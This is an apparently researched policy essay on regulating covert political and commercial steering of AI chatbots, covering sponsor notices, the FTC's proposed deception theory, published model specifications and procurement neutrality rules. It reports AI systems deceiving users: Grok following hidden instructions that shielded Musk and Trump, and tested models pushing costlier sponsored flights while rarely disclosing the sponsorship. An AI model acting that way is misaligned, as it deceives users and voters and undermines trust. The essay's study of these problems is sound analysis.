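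Lin thinks Elections Canada could close part of this gap with new guidance. The agency already treats a paid influencer's post as advertising because it considers the party to be buying access to an audience, whereas the FEC declined to cover such posts. By the same reasoning, a party buys advertising if it pays another website to host its chatbot, a platform to promote it, or a distributor for each conversation. Lin also likens the computing cost of each reply to a placement cost. That comparison is too broad because every chatbot has computing costs, including one on a party's own website, which the brief elsewhere says would generally fall outside the advertising rules.

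The rest of the plan needs legislation. In the regulated periods before elections, the law would presume that a chatbot is partisan advocacy if a party, a candidate or a regulated third party deploys it. Throughout the year, any chatbot deployed for partisan persuasion would have to display a persistent notice that identifies it as an AI and names its sponsor. News organizations, individual voters and academic researchers would be exempt.

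Lin would require sponsors to keep a written "instruction set" and give it to the authorities on request, because a public archive of advertisements cannot capture answers that differ for each user. The instruction set would state what the chatbot may promote or oppose, which claims and topics are off limits, and its escalation rules. For covert steering, this record could be more useful than the notice because it comes close to the hidden instruction.

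Erikson, an independent writer, begins with a voter who asks a general assistant for advice. She wants governments to strengthen their existing tagline rules and to make online platforms, including chatbots, show users when and how an advertiser has targeted them with a political or issue advertisement. She also warns that a chatbot's owner could promote favoured parties, and that the US government could use orders or legislation to influence foreign elections through American chatbots. Although she supports sponsor disclosure, she relies on independent audits and company policies on voting advice to address this kind of bias, where there is no advertiser.

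Erikson also reports that major online platforms stopped carrying political advertising in the EU altogether after it brought in its disclosure rules. A similar law for chatbots might produce few labelled political messages, because developers could refuse to sell them. Critics of political advertising might welcome that, but small campaigns would lose an open way to reach voters, and hidden steering would compete with fewer openly political messages.

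In the United States, Senator Edward Markey has questioned AI companies about advertising in chatbots but has not yet proposed a statute. In letters to the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, published by Senator Markey's office (2026) on 22 January, he warned that companies could weave advertisements into a chatbot's conversation so that they looked like any other response. He also raised the possibility that an advertiser could pay a developer to train its model more heavily on certain commercial content, which no existing sponsorship law was written to address. He asked what notice users would get if a commercial agreement influenced a response, and whether the companies would promise not to let such agreements shape training without clear disclosure. The letters concern products, and mention politics only as a sensitive subject, like health, that advertisers should avoid. But a political campaign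 could pay for training in the same way as a company selling products.

### Advertising in ChatGPT

OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in the United States on 9 February 2026. In August, the company reported in *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) that its advertising revenue was running at an annual rate of $1 billion. By October, more than 100,000 advertisers had used ChatGPT's advertising service, which then covered 89 countries, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*.

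Users of ChatGPT's free plan and the cheaper Go plan may see a labelled advertisement below an answer. OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT* explains that separate systems choose the advertisements and that advertisers cannot shape, rank or alter the answers. By default the chat model cannot see the advertisement, though a user can share it with the model and ask questions about it. This design makes sponsorship easy to label because the advertisement is visibly separate from the answer, as on a newspaper page, and the label applies to everything in the advertisement.

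Political advertisers cannot currently use the service. The 20 November 2026 version of OpenAI's *Ad policies* bans advertisements for or against political actors, elections, public policy or contested social issues. Its examples include taxes, so the business federation could not buy an advertisement below ChatGPT's answers about the tax vote. Government bodies may not advertise at all, even to publicize a public service. The company also keeps all advertisements out of conversations that involve political advocacy or persuasion.

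A second restriction applies to operators. OpenAI's *Political Campaigning Restrictions* bars customers from using its models to generate or distribute campaign messages at scale for or against a candidate, party or ballot measure. A party that built a persuasive chatbot on an OpenAI model would risk breaking its contract. It could use an openly available model instead, and Lin notes that such models can also be highly effective at producing persuasive claims.

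OpenAI can revise these policies at will. It changed its advertising rules four times between March and August 2026 and now accepts some health and finance advertisements (Southern, 2026, *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT*). Anthropic promises that Claude will carry no advertising, but it could change that policy too. While OpenAI's ban on political advertisements lasts, a law that extended political taglines to ChatGPT's advertisements would have nothing to label. Its practical value would come from forbidding secret deals over the chatbot's answers.

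### A secret deal fits the template

Suppose the business federation pays a developer to have its assistant stress the costs to employers. The questions that arise under the older laws can all be answered in this case. The federation is the sponsor, the contract and invoice prove the payment, and the developer can show a notice because it knows what it sold. Users would learn about a sponsor they could not have guessed from the assistant's name or appearance.

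A developer could deliver its side of the deal with very little work. In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested 23 models as flight-booking assistants. The system prompt suggested, but did not require, that they favour airlines that paid the company a commission. Eighteen of the models recommended a sponsored flight more than half the time, although it cost almost twice as much as the unsponsored alternative. In a separate test of disclosure, GPT-5.1 failed to mention the sponsorship in 89% of cases and Claude 4.5 Opus in 98%. A law could not safely rely on the model to disclose sponsorship, so the developer's or operator's software would have to display the notice.

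The American rule that station employees must report outside payments to management would also work well for chatbots. If an outsider had bribed either of the employees whom xAI blamed for altering Grok's instructions, the company might not have known it had anything to disclose unless the law required the employee to report the payment.

Yet even a willing developer may find it hard to say what the sponsor bought. Qiu and Mei distinguish promoting a particular product from framing a subject so that a whole category looks better. They suggest that industry associations are natural customers for framing, because an association can benefit without being named. The federation fits that description, and it might pay for a change of emphasis across thousands of answers about jobs, schools and public spending without any one sentence that the developer could mark as sponsored.

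### When nobody pays

A developer's owner who changes the assistant's answers out of conviction has no outside sponsor to name. A law could call the owner the sponsor, but Grok's users would then learn from the notice only that xAI or Elon Musk is behind its answers, which they already know. The sponsor's name would not reveal that somebody has told the chatbot to ignore certain sources. This problem is deeper than the lack of a payment because it would remain even if lawmakers rewrote the trigger for disclosure.

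The duty could instead depend on purpose, applying whenever a developer or operator deliberately shaped answers to favour a political side, with or without payment. Grok's instruction of February 2025, which shielded Musk and Donald Trump by name, would be easy to classify. The July 2025 instruction to assume that some media information is biased would be much harder. xAI could say that it wanted accuracy, and an investigator would need internal messages to show otherwise, so a developer that didn't put its aims in writing could escape the duty.

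A purpose test would also cover many ordinary instructions. Developers tell their models to present several views, avoid endorsing candidates and correct false claims about voting. These instructions all change political answers, and partisans may see any of them as helping the other side. Exempting instructions that promote balance would require officials to decide which answers were balanced. Without any exemption, nearly every assistant would carry a political notice, and users could not tell which ones somebody had actually steered.

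Another reply is that the steering itself is an in-kind campaign contribution. Under American law, anything of value given to influence a federal election is a contribution, and corporations may not contribute to candidates. The group End Citizens United made a similar argument about a livestream on X. On 12 August 2024, X streamed a conversation of more than two hours between Musk and Trump, in which Musk backed Trump's candidacy. The group complained that X had made an illegal corporate contribution.

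In the FEC's *First General Counsel's Report* on the complaint, dated 31 March 2025, staff lawyers applied a three-part test: someone other than the campaign must pay for the communication, the candidate or campaign must be involved in it, and it must be of a kind the rules cover. The lawyers thought X appeared to meet the first requirement just by using corporate resources to host the event, and Trump's participation appeared to meet the second. But the livestream was neither a broadcast nor a message placed for a fee on someone else's website, so the rules didn't cover it, and the lawyers recommended dismissal.

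This complaint failed because of the exemption for the internet, which a legislature could narrow. The lack of an outside payer did not defeat it, because the lawyers were ready to count a company's spending on its own platform. Grok's answers also appear in an app and on a social network that its own company controls, so the exemption would probably protect them today.

Narrowing the exemption would still leave two difficulties. An owner who steers an assistant without consulting the campaign has not coordinated with anyone, so the steering would fail the test even if the rules covered the internet. The contribution would also be hard to value. X's livestream needed staff and equipment, but adding a sentence to a system prompt costs almost nothing, however many voters it reaches. Canada's rules on reporting a chatbot's development and running costs would cover a campaign's own chatbot, but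 an owner could steer an existing assistant without noticeably raising its costs.

A successful contribution claim would lead only to an entry in a financial report or a penalty for a forbidden gift. Either might deter a company from working with a campaign, but neither would give users a notice, so the person asking about the tax vote would still see an ordinary answer.

### What counts as political between elections

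Election dates and lists of candidates can often determine what election law covers. But people ask chatbots about tax, immigration and policing all year, and an organized interest may want to change their minds long before anyone drafts a bill. Lin's year-round duty would apply to partisan persuasion, so it would cover a chatbot that praises a party leader. It is less clear whether it would cover one that warns that a tax rise would drive employers away, before any party has proposed one.

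OpenAI's advertising policy uses a much broader definition that includes contested social issues. A company can use such a definition because a mistake loses it one advertisement. Under a statute with the same wording, a climate charity or a church would have to work out which of its chatbot's answers needed a political notice, and it would face a fine if it got this wrong.

After Musk promised to fix Grok's earlier answer about the greatest threat to Western civilisation, its answer changed to low fertility rates. The subject matters to Musk's politics, but the change concerned no candidate, party or law, so it is hard to say whether it counts as political.

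A workable statute probably needs to cover subjects that an official can check against a list, such as candidates, parties, governments, ballot measures and bills before a legislature. But a sponsor could then spend a year shaping public opinion before a bill existed without having to tell users. A definition broad enough to prevent this would cover most conversations about public affairs.

### Attaching a notice to a changing answer

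A sponsor notice is simple on a campaign's own chatbot, which has one sponsor and one purpose, so a line can stay at the top of the screen throughout. On a general assistant, the same line would appear even during requests for recipes or homework help. If there were several sponsors, it would become a list that few people read.

The developer could instead tie the notice to the subject of the instruction. If the federation has paid for an instruction about the income tax, software can detect conversations about that tax and display the federation's name beside the answer. The software will make mistakes, however. A resident might not mention the tax when she asks whether her brother's firm is likely to move next year, and the hidden instruction could affect the answer without triggering the notice. The safest course is to include the paid instruction in the system prompt only when the notice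 is on the screen.

Steering through training has no such switch. Once a sponsor's material has altered the model, it may influence answers on subjects the sponsor and developer never discussed, and the developer cannot say which answers it changed. A general notice that the federation paid for part of the training would be true, but the resident could not tell from it whether the sponsorship affected the answer she got.

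Notices about targeting are also hard to apply to chatbots, because EU law and Erikson's proposal assume that somebody chose the audience. In the flight experiment, Wu and colleagues gave the models the same sponsorship instruction for all customers, but the models recommended the expensive flight to 64.1% of users who seemed well off and 48.6% of those who seemed poor. A political instruction might likewise lead a model to press some users harder than others, and the sponsor could truthfully report that it had targeted no one.

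Qiu and Mei object that even a perfectly placed notice doesn't tell users how much to discount an answer, because they can't compare it with the unsteered one. If the steering is in the system prompt, a developer could address this by offering a second answer generated without the paid instruction. In the tax example, that answer would include the university study that the steered answer left out. The developer would bear the cost of the second answer, and a sponsor might well refuse to pay for influence that users could switch off.

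### A model rule

The draft below combines the older laws' reliance on an outside sponsor, the British approach to campaigns' own material, and Lin's idea of a record of instructions.

1. A developer or operator must notify users if it shapes a chatbot's answers for or against a candidate, a party, a government, a ballot measure or a bill before a legislature, and does so in return for anything of value or at the request of a campaign or a government.
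2. Whenever a conversation reaches that subject, the notice must appear beside the answer and name the subject and whoever paid or asked. The model itself may not write the notice. A developer must pass the same information to operators that use its model.
3. A party, candidate or registered campaign group that offers a chatbot must show its own name throughout every conversation, whether or not anyone has paid.
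4. The developer or operator must keep the instruction or training material, its dates and any contract for seven years, and give them to the regulator on request. An employee who takes a payment to steer answers must report it to the employer.
5. No duty arises from a slant that nobody intended or from instructions that the user gave.

For the federation's deal, the notice might read, "The State Business Federation paid to influence this assistant's answers about the income tax vote." Users would not learn from it which way the answers were slanted or that the chatbot had skipped a study. If the notice also included the aim of the instruction, it would be an intent disclosure, which tells users what the chatbot has been instructed to persuade them of.

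| Case | Notice required? | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Paid steering | Yes | An outsider has paid |
| Owner's steering | No | No outsider has paid or asked |
| Operator's steering | Sometimes | A campaign must name itself, but a bank acting on its own views owes no notice |
| Government-required steering | Yes, on paper | The government's request triggers the duty |
| Source seeding | No | The developer has made no deal and may know nothing |
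| Unintended slant | No | Clause 5 exempts it |

Government-required steering meets the test, but a disclosure rule would be harder to apply in practice. A government that secretly demanded favourable answers would not want to enforce a rule that exposed them, and it might forbid the developer to reveal the request. The rule is more likely to work against steering by foreign governments. A Canadian regulator could require a Chinese developer to tell Canadian users that the Chinese government's demands affect its chatbot's answers about Tiananmen Square, although collecting a fine from a company with no Canadian office would be harder.

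A small addition could cover some source seeding. Broadcasters must announce political scripts that they receive for free, but they know who supplied them, whereas a chatbot fetches a web page without dealing with its author. If the page carries a sponsor's name or a British imprint, the law could require the chatbot to repeat that name beside any claim it takes from the page. This would apply only to groups that had labelled their pages honestly.

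The largest gap is that clause 1 does not cover owners. A wealthy supporter who pays a developer for favourable answers must be named in a notice, but he can avoid this by buying the developer and ordering the same answers.

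## The case for treating hidden steering as consumer deception

A wealthy supporter who buys a developer avoids the sponsor notice, but his company is still subject to consumer protection law. If it tells the public that its assistant is impartial while secretly instructing it to favour one side, it misleads its customers. The law treats that as a wrong in itself, regardless of who gave the instruction or whether anyone paid for it.

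In the United States, the main law against consumer deception is Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which forbids unfair or deceptive business practices. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the federal consumer protection agency, enforces it. On 1 July 2026, the FTC proposed a policy statement that would apply the ban on deception to AI companies whose systems pursue hidden ideological aims.

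### The deception test

The FTC published its test for deception in 1983. To prove a case, it must show that

1. a company made a representation, left something out or engaged in some practice,
2. this was likely to mislead consumers who were acting reasonably in the circumstances, and
3. it was material, meaning likely to affect what consumers decide or do about the product.

The FTC doesn't have to prove that the company deceived any particular person, as Jindia, Benavidez and Wood note in *Comments of Free Press* (2026), a submission from a media advocacy group that opposes the proposal. The company's motive is also irrelevant, according to *Comment of Bilal Sayyed on the Federal Trade Commission’s Proposed Policy Statement* (2026). Sayyed, who ran the FTC's policy planning office from 2018 to 2021, agrees that undisclosed steering can deceive consumers but disputes much of the FTC's reasoning.

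In the tax example, suppose the developer advertises that its assistant "weighs all the evidence it finds", but uses the system prompt to tell it to ignore sources reporting that few employers leave. The advertisement is a representation, and it misleads the resident because she would reasonably take it to mean that the assistant had considered the university study. The claim is also material if many users would switch to another chatbot on learning of the instruction. The FTC would only have to compare the advertisement with the system prompt. It would not need to decide whether employers really leave, or find a false sentence in the answer.

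In *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction*, Moriarty (2026), a privacy lawyer who advised a former FTC chair, explains this by distinguishing statements about a model from statements by a model. Moriarty reads the proposal as covering only statements about models. On that reading, a company may build a chatbot with a political agenda as long as it doesn't claim or imply that the chatbot has none.

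The materiality requirement limits how far the law covers political steering. According to the law firm Reed Smith's summary, *FTC proposes policy prohibiting deceptive steering of AI products and services*, a deception is material only if it affects a consumer's conduct or decision about a product or service, and a vote on a tax is neither. Section 5 protects the resident as a customer of the chatbot company, so if most users would keep using the chatbot after learning of the instruction, the FTC would struggle to show materiality even if the instruction had changed their votes.

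### The FTC's proposal

The proposal grew out of an effort to stop states from regulating AI. Moriarty recounts that in July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI laws, and that an attempt to add it to a defence bill also failed. In December 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which gave the FTC 90 days to explain when the ban on deception overrides state laws that require changes to the "truthful outputs of AI models". The FTC missed the deadline by almost four months, and its two remaining commissioners approved the proposal 2–0.

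The Federal Register still listed the FTC's *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) as proposed at the end of August, a month after the comment deadline. The FTC does not appear to have issued a final version since.

The FTC first concludes that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have promised consumers, outright or by implication, the best answers that their technology and resources allow. It bases this on the companies' marketing, including "Meet your thinking partner" and "truth-seeking AI companion".

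The next claim is that consumers rely on the promise. PPC Land's *FTC move could force Colorado to rewrite new AI bias law* cites a Forbes column about Anthropic research for the figure that over 90% of users do not check an AI's answers. If so, few users would catch a steered answer by themselves.

On this theory, a company breaks the promise when it steers its system away from the objectives that users set or would reasonably expect, without adequately telling them. The FTC says users have no reason to expect outputs "distorted by undisclosed ideological objectives". Its example is a developer that secretly trains a model to alter its answers to factual questions to correct "historical injustices". Users might then pay for a service that doesn't work as advertised, or act on worse advice than the system could have given.

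The FTC accepts that AI systems usually pursue several objectives at once and that users often expect this. It exempts refusals to produce illegal content and measures against cyberattacks. It also excludes hallucinations, which are false statements caused by a model's technical limits. But the law firm Spencer Fane (2026) points out that a company may still be deceiving people if it overstates its system's reliability.

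An unintended political slant differs somewhat from a hallucination, because every sentence in a slanted answer may be true. It would presumably still fall outside the proposal, since the FTC's theory concerns deliberate design.

A company can avoid liability by telling users about the steering. According to Consumer Finance Monitor's *FTC takes aim at AI accuracy* (2026), a line in the terms of service is not enough, and the notice must be more prominent and persistent the further the practice departs from what users expect. The FTC adds, in a passage reproduced in Compliance Alliance's *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), that the company must make clear that it is putting other objectives ahead of those users asked for or would expect.

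That standard is stricter than sponsor disclosure. Naming the State Business Federation as the payer would not satisfy the FTC. The developer would probably have to give an intent disclosure, such as "This assistant has instructions to stress the costs of the tax rise to employers".

### Whether Section 5 overrides state law

Executive Order 14365 required the FTC to address preemption, the principle that federal law overrides conflicting state law. The FTC chose Colorado's Artificial Intelligence Act as its example. The Act's original version required companies to guard against algorithmic discrimination in decisions about matters such as jobs, housing and loans. When it announced the proposal, the FTC (2026) said the Act appeared to coerce companies into altering their models' output to advance the state's ideological objectives. On this argument, a company that obeyed the Act would be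 deceiving its users, so the Act would conflict with Section 5.

By then Colorado had replaced the original law. The state House passed the new version 57 to 6 in May 2026. According to PPC Land, it includes new rules on disclosure and consumer rights in automated decisions. The FTC acknowledges the revision but still names the Act as a reason a company might steer its system.

Moriarty explains that because Congress has not said the FTC Act overrides state law, the FTC has to show that the two conflict. They conflict if nobody can obey both or if the state law obstructs Congress's goals. Sayyed and Moriarty both think the FTC's own position on disclosure defeats its claim of a conflict. If a clear notice cures the deception, a company can follow Colorado's law and still comply with Section 5 by telling users what it has done. The International Center for Law & Economics, a research organization,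 also found that state AI laws generally don't make it impossible to comply with the FTC Act.

The remaining argument is about obstruction, a doctrine that Moriarty notes courts have narrowed and FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson called "incoherent" when he was Virginia's solicitor general. Sayyed adds that a nonbinding policy statement cannot override anything. To create binding duties, the FTC would have to use a much slower rulemaking process, with hearings and court review.

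Even a weak legal claim can change what companies do. In *AI Policy Statement, Matter No. P264200* (2026), the Lawyers’ Committee for Civil Rights Under Law warns that businesses may cut back on complying with state civil rights laws to avoid trouble with the FTC.

The FTC's argument would not threaten a state law that required developers to disclose sponsors or political instructions. Such a law would not change the chatbot's answers, and it would tell users more about them, which Section 5 encourages. A greater threat could come from another part of the executive order, which directs the FCC to consider a federal reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state laws.

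### What AI companies have actually promised

Sayyed objects that the FTC has inferred a promise from puffery, the vague or exaggerated praise that consumers don't take literally. "Like an expert in your pocket", another slogan that the FTC quotes, contains no checkable claim about political instructions. Sayyed also objects to deriving one industry-wide promise from several companies' slogans. The FTC normally needs outside evidence, such as a survey, that consumers understood an ad to make an implied claim, unless the claim is reasonably clear from the ad's own words. The International Center for Law & Economics examined what the major AI providers tell the public and concluded that the FTC might have no viable basis for enforcement.

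The earlier AI cases were easier because the companies had made specific claims that the FTC could test against their products. DoNotPay said its chatbot could replace a human lawyer, and IntelliVision made claims about the accuracy of its facial recognition software.

Moriarty sees a further difficulty in the FTC's case law. International Harvester sold tractors that could spray hot fuel, and FTC staff argued that offering a tractor for sale implied that it was reasonably safe. The commissioners refused to treat the company's silence as deception, because that would expand the concept "virtually without limits". They instead allowed an unfairness claim based on the injuries.

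The FTC has taken no position on whether hidden steering is unfair. To establish that it is, the agency would have to show that it causes substantial injury that users can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by benefits elsewhere. Sayyed doubts that receiving a politically disagreeable answer would qualify, since the FTC doesn't ordinarily treat emotional or subjective harm as enough.

These objections are strong when the deception claim rests on slogans, but much weaker when a company has said something specific. OpenAI tells users that advertisers cannot influence ChatGPT's answers. If it secretly took the federation's money to add a line to the system prompt, that statement would be false, and the FTC wouldn't need a survey to interpret it. xAI began publishing Grok's prompts after the "white genocide" incident, so leaving a political instruction out of the published version could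 make the publication misleading. A company that told its chatbot to deny having political instructions could hardly argue that it had only kept quiet.

### What users expect, and what counts as accurate

The Lawyers' Committee disputes the FTC's premise that consumers trust AI, citing surveys in which many Americans said they did not. Sayyed argues that the 90% figure is little evidence of what people think the developer trained the system to do. People who don't check an answer are relying on it, but they may well expect the system to balance accuracy against safety, legality and tone.

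A user who distrusts a chatbot because it makes mistakes may not suspect that its owner has told it to ignore a set of sources. The FTC could test this by showing users a real instruction and asking whether they had expected it and whether they would have chosen another product. Their answers would bear on both deception and materiality. Sayyed suggests that the FTC use its power to demand information from companies, or a formal rulemaking, to establish what companies promise, what consumers expect and whether the suspected steering happens.

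Sayyed also notes that the FTC has traditionally been cautious about acting against sellers of cheap products that people buy often and can easily judge for themselves, because a seller who misleads them soon loses their business. Chatbots are cheap, and users can compare several at once. But an omission is hard to judge by reading the answer. The resident may see that one chatbot mentions the university study and another doesn't, without learning that an instruction caused the difference.

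"Accuracy" is harder to defend as a legal standard. The law firm ZwillGen's *Truth Isn't a Factory Setting* (2026) argues that the FTC misunderstands both the word and how companies build AI systems. Whether a tax rise would bring in $400 million is at least a factual question, but people can reasonably disagree about whether it is a good idea, and the FTC can't find that only one of their answers is accurate.

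Sayyed would confine the theory to what an investigator can verify, such as whether a system followed a stated constraint, consulted the sources it was said to consult, or avoided specified data. This version would cover the hidden instruction to skip studies about employers, provided the company had said its assistant considered all the evidence. It would also fit Grok's February 2025 instruction to ignore sources critical of Musk and Trump. An instruction merely to stress the employers' costs would be much harder to cover, since the developer could call it a choice of emphasis. The narrower rule is easier to defend in court, but it would still allow some effective steering.

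### One-sided examples

The FTC's examples of hidden ideology all come from the left. According to Sayyed, they include "equity", "left-wing ideology" and efforts to avoid unequal effects on different groups. The FTC exempts safety refusals, Sayyed says, without testing them against users' expectations. But when an undisclosed safety rule blocks a request, the user also doesn't get what she asked for. Sayyed wants the same test for every hidden objective, with liability only where the FTC can prove that users had a specific expectation and that the assistant materially departed from it.

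The evidence behind the examples is thin. The Lawyers' Committee found that the proposal cites no documented case of a company deceiving a user by trying to comply with civil rights or AI laws. According to Sayyed, the suggestion that developers secretly train models to distort facts comes from a single Fox News report about an Anthropic employee's remarks. The Grok incidents are far better documented, and the February 2025 instruction protected Trump as well as Musk.

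Jindia and colleagues discuss Grok at length as an example of a harmful chatbot, but they don't want the FTC to use its theory against xAI. They believe doing so would raise the same First Amendment problems as using it against a liberal chatbot, and they prefer transparency and independent audits.

A neutral rule would address the objection to the examples, but the FTC would still choose which cases to bring. Moriarty notes that the agency no longer has commissioners from the opposing party who could criticize or vouch for those choices. He also contrasts the proposal with Ferguson's earlier dissent from the FTC's decision to refer a complaint about Snap's chatbot to the Justice Department. State attorneys general had accused Snap of presenting that chatbot as safe for children even though it gave them dangerous advice.

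Even so, Moriarty expects later commissions to find the reasoning useful. For example, users might reasonably expect a chatbot to recommend products in their interest rather than a paid partner's, and the FTC could pursue a company whose chatbot secretly favored the partner. The same reasoning would cover a paid political recommendation.

The FTC can already investigate AI companies without a final statement. In October 2026 it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer protection violations (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026). It later demanded testimony from Anthropic executives (Curi, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*, 2026). That inquiry is about safety rather than political steering, but the FTC could use the same powers to uncover a hidden system prompt.

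### The Missouri letters

In July 2025, a year before the FTC's proposal, Andrew Bailey, then Missouri's attorney general, made a similar argument in letters to Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta. Some of their chatbots had put Trump last when asked to rank the last five presidents on antisemitism. Bailey argued that the companies presented their products as neutral sources of fact, so such answers might breach Missouri's consumer protection law. He demanded any internal records about suppressing or down-ranking information to produce a curated response.

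Those records could have been good evidence of steering, but the rankings were a poor reason to suspect it. Ranking five presidents on antisemitism is a matter of judgement, and a chatbot might put Trump last because of its training data, its search results or the wording of the question. Microsoft also received a letter, even though its Copilot had reportedly declined to rank the presidents.

Bailey inferred a deceptive design from answers he disliked. An official who does this can cost a company a lot of money before anyone has found a hidden instruction, and the company can end the dispute by changing the answers. A safer use of the theory would start with a leaked prompt, a whistleblower or a specific promise that tests contradict.

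### The six cases

| Case | Likely to count as deception? | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Paid steering | Yes | A hidden sponsor defeats users' expectations, and some developers expressly deny having one |
| Owner's steering | Yes, if the company has claimed or implied otherwise | The test needs no sponsor |
| Operator's steering | Sometimes | Section 5 covers an ordinary business but is a poor fit for a campaign |
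| Government-required steering | Yes, in principle | A government's demand does not make a false impression true |
| Source seeding | Rarely | The developer did not design the slant, and the outside group promised the user nothing |
| Unintended slant | Only if the company has made a specific claim of neutrality | The FTC's proposal concerns deliberate design, but companies need evidence for factual claims |

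The deception test improves most on sponsor disclosure when an AI company's owner does the steering, because a sponsorship law would then have no outside sponsor to identify. Musk has promoted Grok as a "maximum-truth-seeking AI", a claim that the February 2025 instruction undercut. xAI could call the slogan puffery, and it blamed an employee for the instruction, but the FTC could at least ask whether the product matched the claim.

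An owner who is open about his politics has a better defence. Gab could advertise its chatbot Arya as conservative and instruct it to answer that way without deceiving anyone about its general outlook. Musk's public promise to "fix" an answer he disliked is less clearly a defence. The FTC expects a disclosure to be prominent enough to change what users believe, and many Grok users will never have seen the promise.

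Consumer protection law and election law cover different operators. A shop that secretly gives its help-desk chatbot a political slant does not have to give a sponsor notice, but it might be deceiving its customers, although it has probably promised them little about politics. The FTC cannot pursue a bank for the same thing, because the FTC Act leaves banks to their own regulators. It is also unlikely to pursue a political party over its chatbot, since Section 5 concerns commerce and the FTC has little power over non-profit bodies. Election law covers the party more easily.

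The FTC insists that complying with state law does not excuse deception. By the same reasoning, a Chinese developer could not defend hidden censorship by saying that Beijing required it, and an American developer could not excuse secret changes made to please the White House. But the FTC wrote its proposal under a presidential order, and the administration already sets ideological conditions for the AI it buys, so the agency is unlikely to act against steering that the president wants.

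Consumer deception rules mostly don't cover source seeding, the planting of pages for AI assistants to retrieve. The think tank FDD observes in *Regarding the Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy* (2026) that the FTC concentrates on companies that intentionally manipulate outputs or misrepresent their systems. A developer whose assistant retrieves planted pages without the developer's knowledge does neither, unless the developer has advertised that its search results are free of such material.

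An unintended slant can become deceptive if a company advertises its assistant as neutral. For example, a developer might claim that independent tests found no political lean in its assistant when no such tests took place. The FTC requires a reasonable basis for factual claims, so the developer could be liable even if nobody steered the assistant, a case that sponsor disclosure would not cover.

Because the FTC's theory depends on companies' promises, a developer could easily reduce its risk by dropping claims about truth and helpfulness and saying only that its assistant "may reflect a range of influences". The FTC would probably reject that wording as too vague to reveal a particular political instruction. But without the earlier claims, the FTC would have to rely more on what users assume about chatbots in general, the part of its theory with the least evidence.

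## The case for published rules, neutrality conditions or bans

Lawmakers could instead impose duties that apply regardless of what a developer has promised its customers or whether anyone paid for the steering. They could require developers to publish their assistants' instructions, bar the government from buying assistants with a hidden political aim, forbid assistants from giving voting advice, have users pick the assistant's political viewpoint, or require independent audits.

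### Publishing the instructions

The America First Policy Institute's *AI Transparency*, a brief from a think tank allied with President Trump, calls for a federal law that would make the largest developers publish a model specification. The specification would have to cover the model's intended values, its policies for answering different kinds of question, and any post-training changes that shape its answers. Developers would also have to publish the results of their political neutrality tests. The law would protect employee whistleblowers from retaliation and might give them a share of the penalty. The government would have no say in which values a company chose.

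The institute expects disclosure to work through customers, who could switch to another assistant, and through courts, which could compare a company's safeguards with those its competitors had published. In the tax example, the developer would have to publish its instruction to ignore sources reporting that few employers leave, and most developers would probably delete such an instruction rather than publish it.

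Grok's history supports this argument. Users caught the February 2025 instruction, and The New York Times measured the effect of later changes, because they could read Grok's prompts.

Publishing the instructions companies give their models could also settle some suspicions of bias. After critics accused Trump's team of using ChatGPT to calculate tariffs in April 2025, the investor Paul Graham suggested that OpenAI bias the model towards "better policies". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied, "thanks for the feature request; we'll do it". The institute cites this as evidence that executives deliberately bias their models. A flippant reply on social media is weak evidence, but outsiders cannot rule the claim out because they have no record of OpenAI's instructions.

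Developers currently decide for themselves what to publish. OpenAI publishes its Model Spec (updated in December 2025), Anthropic publishes a "constitution" for Claude, and xAI publishes Grok's prompts. According to the America First Policy Institute, most companies publish nothing, and the existing documents lack the detail outsiders would need to check whether a model behaves as its developer says it should.

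The companies' instructions on politics sound similar. Free Systems' *Don't Let AI Choose Your Politics For You* describes an experiment in which a researcher borrowed guidance on answering political questions neutrally from system prompts for Claude, Grok and OpenAI's models. But Grok's July 2025 prompt combined a call for sources representing all sides with the line about biased media. Readers learn little from a general commitment to neutrality unless they can also see the more specific instructions beside it.

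Few ordinary users will read a published specification. In August 2025 a whistleblower leaked Meta's 200-page internal specification to Reuters. It permitted romantic conversations with children, and Meta removed those passages after journalists asked about them. Parents benefited without reading the document, but only because a reporter had read it. A published specification would likewise inform mainly journalists, researchers and rival companies. That may be enough to expose a scandal at a large developer, but it does little for the resident who asks about the tax before anyone has written the story, and reporters are unlikely to examine a small operator's chatbot.

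A more serious objection is that a company can publish one set of instructions and use another. xAI was already publishing prompts when researchers noticed additional hidden instructions in Grok in October 2026. A legal duty to publish would at least make the omission a violation in itself, and the institute's whistleblower rule would give employees a reason to report it. The duty would also have to cover training. The guidelines that reportedly told xAI's annotators to mark "woke ideology" never appeared in a system prompt, but they would count as part of post-training under the institute's proposal.

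### Neutrality as a condition of sale

A government can also refuse to buy steered assistants. On 23 July 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". It allows federal agencies to buy only language models that meet two principles, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. The Office of Management and Budget's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) explains how to apply them.

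Under the neutrality principle, developers may not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgements into a model's answers unless those judgements are "prompted by or otherwise readily accessible to the end user". This is close to a ban on covert political steering, because it applies to judgements that are both deliberate and hidden. The exception would allow an agency to buy an openly conservative assistant, although the principle also requires models to be "neutral, nonpartisan tools".

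Every agency that buys a language model must ask the vendor for its acceptable use policy, a summary of how the model works and performs, guidance for users, and a way to report biased answers. If it wants more assurance, it may also request the system prompts and the results of political bias tests. It can ask about changes made by a reseller, or by anyone to satisfy a government other than the US federal government. The contract should let the agency terminate it if the vendor refuses to correct a violation. By May, the Department of Energy (2026) had turned the principles into its own contracting guidance.

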